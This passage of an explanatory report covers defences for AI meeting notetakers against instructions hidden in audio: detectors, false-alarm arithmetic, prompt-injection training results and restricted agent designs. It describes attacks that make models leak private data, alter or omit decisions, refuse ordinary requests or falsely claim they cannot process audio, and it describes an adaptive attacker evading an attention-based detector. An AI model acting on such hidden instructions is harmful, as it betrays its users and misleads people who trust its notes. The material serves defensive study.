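Liu and colleagues say that CADV performs especially well against high-frequency attacks and DolphinAttack, but DolphinAttack succeeded in about a third of cases, more often than any other method. These results come from the digitally mixed recordings in their benchmark, so the figure may differ for real ultrasound.

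In tests on one model, CADV protected better than two methods that added defensive wording to the prompt. The researchers say this is because a prompt can influence the model only after the mixed sound has reached it.

The false-alarm test mixed 200 harmless instructions with each of six kinds of background noise. CADV wrongly flagged none of the instructions in a station, 0.5% in street traffic, 1% on a bus and 1.5% in a park. The rate rose to 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room where several people were talking. If errors were independent, a user who gave ten instructions in that meeting room would have about a 1% chance of avoiding a false alarm.

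The rate is high because CADV assumes there is only one trusted speaker. In a meeting, a second voice is usually a colleague, and blocking it would remove part of what the notetaker is supposed to record. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious command, but a notetaker that did this whenever two people spoke at once would constantly interrupt the meeting.

A company could record its employees' voices in advance and flag only unfamiliar speakers. Guests would still cause problems, and CADV's designers warn that an attacker could replay or clone a trusted person's voice. The approach also offers little protection against AudioHijack, because its computed changes to music need not contain a second voice. Liu and colleagues did not test that kind of attack.

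### Warnings, self-checks and attention

The last chance to detect hidden instructions is in the text or the language model. With a two-stage notetaker, software can scan the transcript for instructions before the model summarises it. *Sirens' Whisper* says that using a second language model as a judge can reduce malicious inputs, but attackers keep finding new wording to get past such checks.

Audio-language models produce no transcript to scan, so Chen and colleagues tried several other defences. They first warned the model about hidden instructions and gave it examples of normal and attacked conversations. AudioHijack's success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points for most types of misbehaviour, and by more only for refusals and phishing links. Warnings have limited effect because the altered sound influences the model directly.

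They next asked the model to compare its own answer with the user's request. This self-check caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless responses. It worked better on openly malicious answers, but it almost never caught refusals of ordinary requests or false claims that the model couldn't process the audio, both of which can look like normal responses. A summary that left out one decision might be just as hard to catch, because nothing in it would contradict the user's request.

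A third method hid some of the audio tokens from the model and measured how much its logits changed. Chen and colleagues found that hiding a few tokens of altered audio changed the logits less than usual, because the model was so confident in its response. The AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.85, but the equal error rate was 21% to 36%, far too high for routine use.

The best results came from inspecting the model's attention, which AudioHijack draws away from the user's request and towards the altered sound. The researchers measured the difference in attention between the two throughout the network and trained a simple classifier to recognise the pattern. The classifier caught 93% of the attacks (a recall of 0.93), and 98% of the clips it flagged were attacks (a precision of 0.98).

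An adaptive attacker could partly evade this detector by drawing less attention to the altered sound. Doing so reduced the detector's precision to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, meaning it missed about three in ten attacks, while AudioHijack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points. The researchers don't say whether retraining the classifier on these weaker attacks would restore its performance.

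This method requires access to the model's attention weights. A company that runs its own audio-language model could add it, but a notetaker company that uses another provider's model through an API usually can't see those weights and would need the provider to run the check.

### False alarms in 10,000 meetings

If attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one meeting in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, though nobody knows the real rate. A detector with a 4% false positive rate would flag about 400 of the 9,999 harmless meetings. If it also had the self-check's 28% chance of catching the attacked meeting, only about one alarm in 1,400 would be real.

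The table shows the same calculation for other detectors, with each meeting treated as one recording. Chen and colleagues give precision instead of a false positive rate for the attention detector, so those two rows are calculated on the assumption that half of the test clips were attacks.

| Detector | Chance of catching the attack | False positive rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | 28% | 4% | 400 |
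| Attention, ordinary AudioHijack | 93% | about 1.9% | about 190 |
| Attention, adaptive attacker | 69% | about 7.7% | about 770 |
| NormDetect, ultrasound only | 98% | 2.2% | about 220 |

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends on how common attacks are. Attacks were far more common in the test that produced the 0.98 precision than they would be in ordinary meetings. With one attack in 10,000 meetings, only about one alarm in 200 from the attention detector would be real. For half of all alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every attack would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%.

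False alarms are a bigger problem in long meetings. If a notetaker checked an hour of audio in 15-second pieces, it would make 240 decisions. At a 4% false positive rate, it would raise an average of nearly ten false alarms per harmless meeting. A detector that judged the whole recording at once would avoid this, but a short hidden signal might be harder to find in an hour of speech.

A company could reduce false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree. If the self-check and the attention detector made their mistakes independently, they would both flag only about eight of the harmless meetings. But they would both flag an ordinary AudioHijack attack only 26% of the time, and an adaptive one 19% of the time.

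## How can a notetaker be built and used so that a hidden instruction does little harm?

No filter or detector stops every hidden signal, so a careful developer assumes that some will reach the language model and limits what they can do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recommends this approach to prompt injection in general, arguing that developers may never fully prevent it. They should therefore restrict the system's actions with ordinary software, David C writes, because it follows fixed rules whatever the model outputs.

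### Can a model learn to distrust a transcript?

A notetaker should first treat everything from a meeting as untrusted data, including the audio, the transcript, the chat and any summary. The developer sets its instructions in advance, and nothing in the recording may add to them. This is easier for a notetaker than for a voice assistant because a notetaker doesn't need spoken commands. A product that accepted them during the meeting would lose that advantage.

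The model still has to follow the rule. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested this with text. The researchers planted instructions in material that Gemini retrieved while helping a user. An attack succeeded if Gemini then used an email or calendar function to send private data, such as a passport number, to the attacker. Automated attackers kept rewriting the planted text based on the model's behaviour, and a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 could cost less than $10.

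Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on such attacks, paired with the correct responses. The table shows how often new attacks tailored to each model succeeded.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (ordinary language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
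| Beam Search (random-looking text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Google describes the improvement as an average reduction of about 47%, but this is a drop in percentage points, from an average of 89% to 42%. Much of the drop comes from Beam Search, whose random-looking text would be hard to get through a speech-to-text system. For the two methods that use ordinary language, which a hidden voice could carry, the average fell only from 91% to 62%.

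Shi and colleagues also tried adding defensive wording to Gemini 2.0's prompt. Marking the untrusted text, paraphrasing it, or explaining such attacks with examples had little effect. A warning placed after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, worked much better. Combined with the training, it cut the success rate of the strongest calendar attack on Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. But a notetaker has to share information that is often private, so its developer could not simply copy that warning. The researchers also suspect that the warning would work less well against attacks more complex than those in their test, which need only one extra function call.

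Google says the training didn't noticeably reduce the model's usefulness. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about as well as other top models on a public leaderboard, but this is indirect evidence because the leaderboard doesn't compare the same model with and without the training.

These tests mostly used text, and Shi and colleagues name audio as future work. A warning barely weakened most of the audio attacks by Chen and colleagues, but it resembled the explanation with examples that had also done little for Gemini, so a different warning might work better. But a model that has learned to ignore commands in an email may not resist a computed change to music that contains no words.

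Google has since begun updating its defences continuously. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the company turns each newly discovered attack into many variants and uses them to retrain its detectors and Gemini. It also keeps fixed rules on confirmation, links and combinations of tools in a central system, where staff can update them faster than they can retrain a model. Google tests apps such as Gmail and Docs with and without each new defence, but Gavish gives no success rates and does not mention audio.

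### Separating the reader from the actor

A hijacked model can do less damage if it has no tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once a model has taken in untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

One of these designs uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's instructions and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted material. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a label, and the privileged model refers to the output only by that label. The privileged model can then have a summary sent to the team without reading it.

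In a notetaker, the quarantined model would write the notes. A hidden instruction to email the budget to a supplier would reach only a model that cannot send email or open the budget. A simple notetaker may not need a privileged model, since the organiser can choose the recipients before the meeting and ordinary software can send the notes.

Fixing a notetaker's actions before it processes the meeting protects the company's other data better than it protects the notes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. If the assistant fixes its plan before reading the calendar, an instruction planted there can't add another action, but it can still rewrite the body of the email. An instruction hidden in meeting audio can likewise change a notetaker's summary. The developer can limit these changes by requiring a task's owner to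 be on the attendee list and its deadline to be a date, but these rules don't check whether anyone agreed to the task.

The notes can also carry an instruction to another AI assistant that reads them later, so software should keep treating the notes as untrusted.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness with such designs, because it rarely needs to choose its actions based on the messages it reads. They give no measurements. A notetaker that carries out what people agree in a meeting would lose more, because those agreements are part of the untrusted conversation. The safer design can list the agreed tasks, but a person has to start each one.

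### Fewer permissions

David C passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If a supplier joins a call, the notetaker should lose access to any files the supplier couldn't open. An internal meeting can need the same restriction, because someone may play a video from outside the organization.

*Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, released in May 2026 by six cyber agencies from five countries (CISA, 2026), likewise recommends giving AI agents only the access each task requires. One of its examples of excessive access is a calendar bot that can read all meeting data instead of only the data of the user who asked (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026).

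Experiments with text support strict limits on what an agent may do. Many use AgentDojo, a test in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while some of the material they retrieve contains planted instructions. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) restricted an agent with an ideal policy for each task, and no attack succeeded, however many attempts an adaptive attacker made. This result doesn't show how reliably software can write such policies, but a notetaker performs only a few kinds of task, so its developer could write them by hand.

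Vague requests from users increase the risk. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash in banking tasks succeeded 66.7% of the time when users left the most to the agent, and 13.9% when they specified the task fully. By that logic, asking a notetaker to "follow up on everything we agreed" is more dangerous than asking it to send the notes to four named people.

Developers can also add a guard, separate software that blocks suspected attacks, but it may block legitimate work too. *AutoDojo* reports results for a guard called PIGuard on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. *CT0* (2026) compares two guards, S1 and S2, on 32 tasks with two fixed attacks. All these results come from text.

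| Guard | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Normal tasks completed without it | Normal tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, fixed attacks | Under 10% | 0% | 89.5% | 54.4% |
| S1 | 25% | 6% | 72% | 41% |
| S2 | 25% | 3% | 72% | 69% |

S2 shows that protection need not reduce usefulness much, although the test was small and its attackers did not adapt. When attackers adapted to PIGuard, they still succeeded 8.2% of the time. A filter that looked for fixed text patterns blocked every attack in the *CT0* test, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 tasks that contained an attack, compared with 42 without a guard. A meeting transcript could cause even more false alarms because it is full of genuine instructions.

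### Asking a person first

A confirmation step can stop an unrequested email, download or change to sharing settings. It works best if ordinary software, rather than the model, displays the exact recipients, attachments and text, because a hijacked model can describe the action falsely.

The model also shouldn't decide when to ask for approval. In Chen and colleagues' calendar attack, Voxtral-Mini often asked without being told to, yet most attempts still succeeded. The six agencies advise designers or operators to decide which actions need approval and to require it for high-impact ones.

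Asking the user too often makes an agent less useful. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but the model often put off financial actions when the user had left out details. To test their own defence, the researchers had to tell it to act without asking for clarification. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that users overloaded with approval requests may approve unsafe actions, and that even a vigilant user may miss data hidden in invisible characters.

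They add that reviewing an action by voice is much harder than on a screen. Spoken approval is also risky for a notetaker because a hidden signal that can imitate a command might also imitate a "yes". Approval should therefore come from a click or a typed reply.

### Links and images

Software can remove links from a summary before anyone sees them. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how Gemini shows a notice in place of any link that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as unsafe, and does not load external images. Loading such an image could send private text to an attacker's server without a click.

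A notetaker could go further and delete every link the model writes. Users would lose little, because people rarely read out full web addresses in meetings. Software could copy links from the typed chat into a separate list with the sender's name. Deleting the model's links would also remove those to phishing sites that aren't on any blocklist yet. It wouldn't stop a false phone number or bank account, or an instruction to search for a particular company.

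### Checking the notes against the meeting

The measures described so far mainly prevent unwanted actions. To protect the notes, people need ways to compare them with what happened in the meeting. The checks below follow from how the attacks work, but none of the studies discussed here tested them against hidden audio.

**Links to the source.** Each decision in the summary can link to the time and speaker it came from. The six agencies similarly recommend that AI agents in general show where the main parts of an answer originated. A reader who clicks on "the team approved the order" might find no such passage, or a line that appeared while a video was playing. Ordinary software should check that the quoted words occur at that point, since a hijacked model could supply a false reference. Source links do not reveal omissions, such as a deadline left out of the summary.

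Transcribing the same recording with two unrelated speech-to-text systems can help expose a hidden instruction. An adversarial perturbation made for one system often fails on another, and Chen and colleagues say their own attack transfers poorly between model families. If one system writes a sentence where the other writes nothing, someone should listen to that passage. The systems must differ internally, because two products that share an audio encoder may share its weaknesses.

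A second transcript would not expose a voice recovered from ultrasound, because once the microphone has turned the signal into speech, both systems may transcribe it correctly. Ordinary transcription errors would also cause many false alarms. At 150 words a minute, an hour of talk contains 9,000 words, so two systems that disagreed on 5% of them would produce 450 differences. It would be more practical to compare only the passages behind decisions and tasks, and to look for whole sentences that appear in only one transcript.

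If the notetaker uses an audio-language model and so leaves no transcript, its developer can run a separate speech-to-text system and compare that transcript with the summary. If altered music made the model invent a decision without producing any words, the transcript would probably contain nothing to support that decision. Small errors would be harder to judge, because the model may legitimately use tone of voice or other sounds that the transcript leaves out.

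People who attended the meeting can confirm the decisions before the notetaker sends them to anyone else. Omissions are easier to miss than false statements. To catch them, someone can type the decisions during the meeting, or read them out at the end, and compare that list with the summary. The list must not come from the same model. This takes a few minutes and makes the notetaker less convenient, so it makes most sense for meetings where an error would be serious.

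### The cost of keeping the recording

Most of these checks depend on the recording. Investigators could run it through another system, look for doctored music, or establish that nobody spoke a disputed sentence. But the recording is incomplete evidence, because it may contain a voice recovered from ultrasound but no trace of the ultrasound.

Keeping a record of every meeting also creates an archive that attackers may want to steal. ABC News reports that users often don't know where notetaker companies store their data or for how long, and that some companies resell data or use confidential recordings to train their models. *AI Meeting Assistants* (Thomas and Pregasen, 2026) warns that searchable archives of old conversations raise questions about confidentiality and employee monitoring.

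At tl;dv, for example, the researcher reported the database error in January 2026, and it was still open in July, according to Heaton. tl;dv says someone could have used the exposed meeting IDs to look up transcripts and notes that users had made public. Of the 27,334 meetings the researcher sampled, more than 1,000 were publicly viewable.

A reasonable compromise is to give only the organiser access to the recording and delete it once participants have approved the notes. The company could then no longer check the recording if it discovered an error later. The most sensitive topics can be discussed with the notetaker off. A lawyer quoted by ABC News says nothing substantive until it is off. Amy Dufrane, who heads the human-resources training provider HRCI, thinks companies should not use notetakers at all.

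### Official and vendor advice on audio

The official guidance supports most of these measures but was not written with hidden sound in mind. David C bases the advice on an AI security standard from ETSI, a European standards body. David C also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because failed calls may reveal an attacker who is still experimenting. The post does not mention audio, and the six agencies mention it only when they define generative AI as software that can produce text, images, audio and video.

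They nevertheless recommend using AI agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, which would rule out a notetaker that can search company files during a price negotiation.

Vendors' advice has the same gap. Google's 2025 description of its defences lists emails, documents and calendar invitations as sources of hidden instructions, but not sound. tl;dv's statement concerns access to stored data, a separate problem. A company buying a notetaker would therefore have to ask how the product handles instructions in audio, which tools its language model can use, and whether an administrator can switch those tools off.

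### One notetaker with email access

In the earlier example, a manufacturer's buying team watches a supplier's video, delays an order until safety tests finish on 14 May and, after the supplier leaves, discusses the highest price it would pay. The manufacturer's notetaker can search files, read calendars and send email.

Before the call, the organiser names the people who will receive the notes. Because an outsider is attending, the software turns off file and calendar access. After the call, a model without tools writes the notes, and ordinary software removes links, images and invisible characters. The organiser then checks the decisions against their sources and approves the email on a screen.

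If the supplier also gets notes, the software cuts the transcript at the moment the supplier left and has the model write a separate version from the first part, so the model doesn't see the price discussion when it writes for the supplier. Asking the model to leave out the confidential part would be less safe, because a hidden instruction could tell it to include that part.

| What the hidden instruction asks for | What stops it | What can still go wrong |
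|---|---|---|
| Email the budget file to the supplier | No file access, fixed recipients | Someone restores the access for convenience |
| Tell the supplier the highest price | Separate notes from a shortened transcript | The software records the wrong departure time |
| Add a phishing link | Link removal | A false phone number or company name stays in |
| Say that the team approved the order | Source links and review | The organiser approves without checking |
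| Leave out the 14 May deadline | Comparison with a list kept by a person | Nobody kept a list, or the list omits it too |

The first three protections depend mainly on software that the hidden instruction cannot influence, while the last two depend on people's attention. With this design, an attacker would find it hard to steal a file but might still remove a deadline from the notes, and the team might not notice until after it had placed the order.
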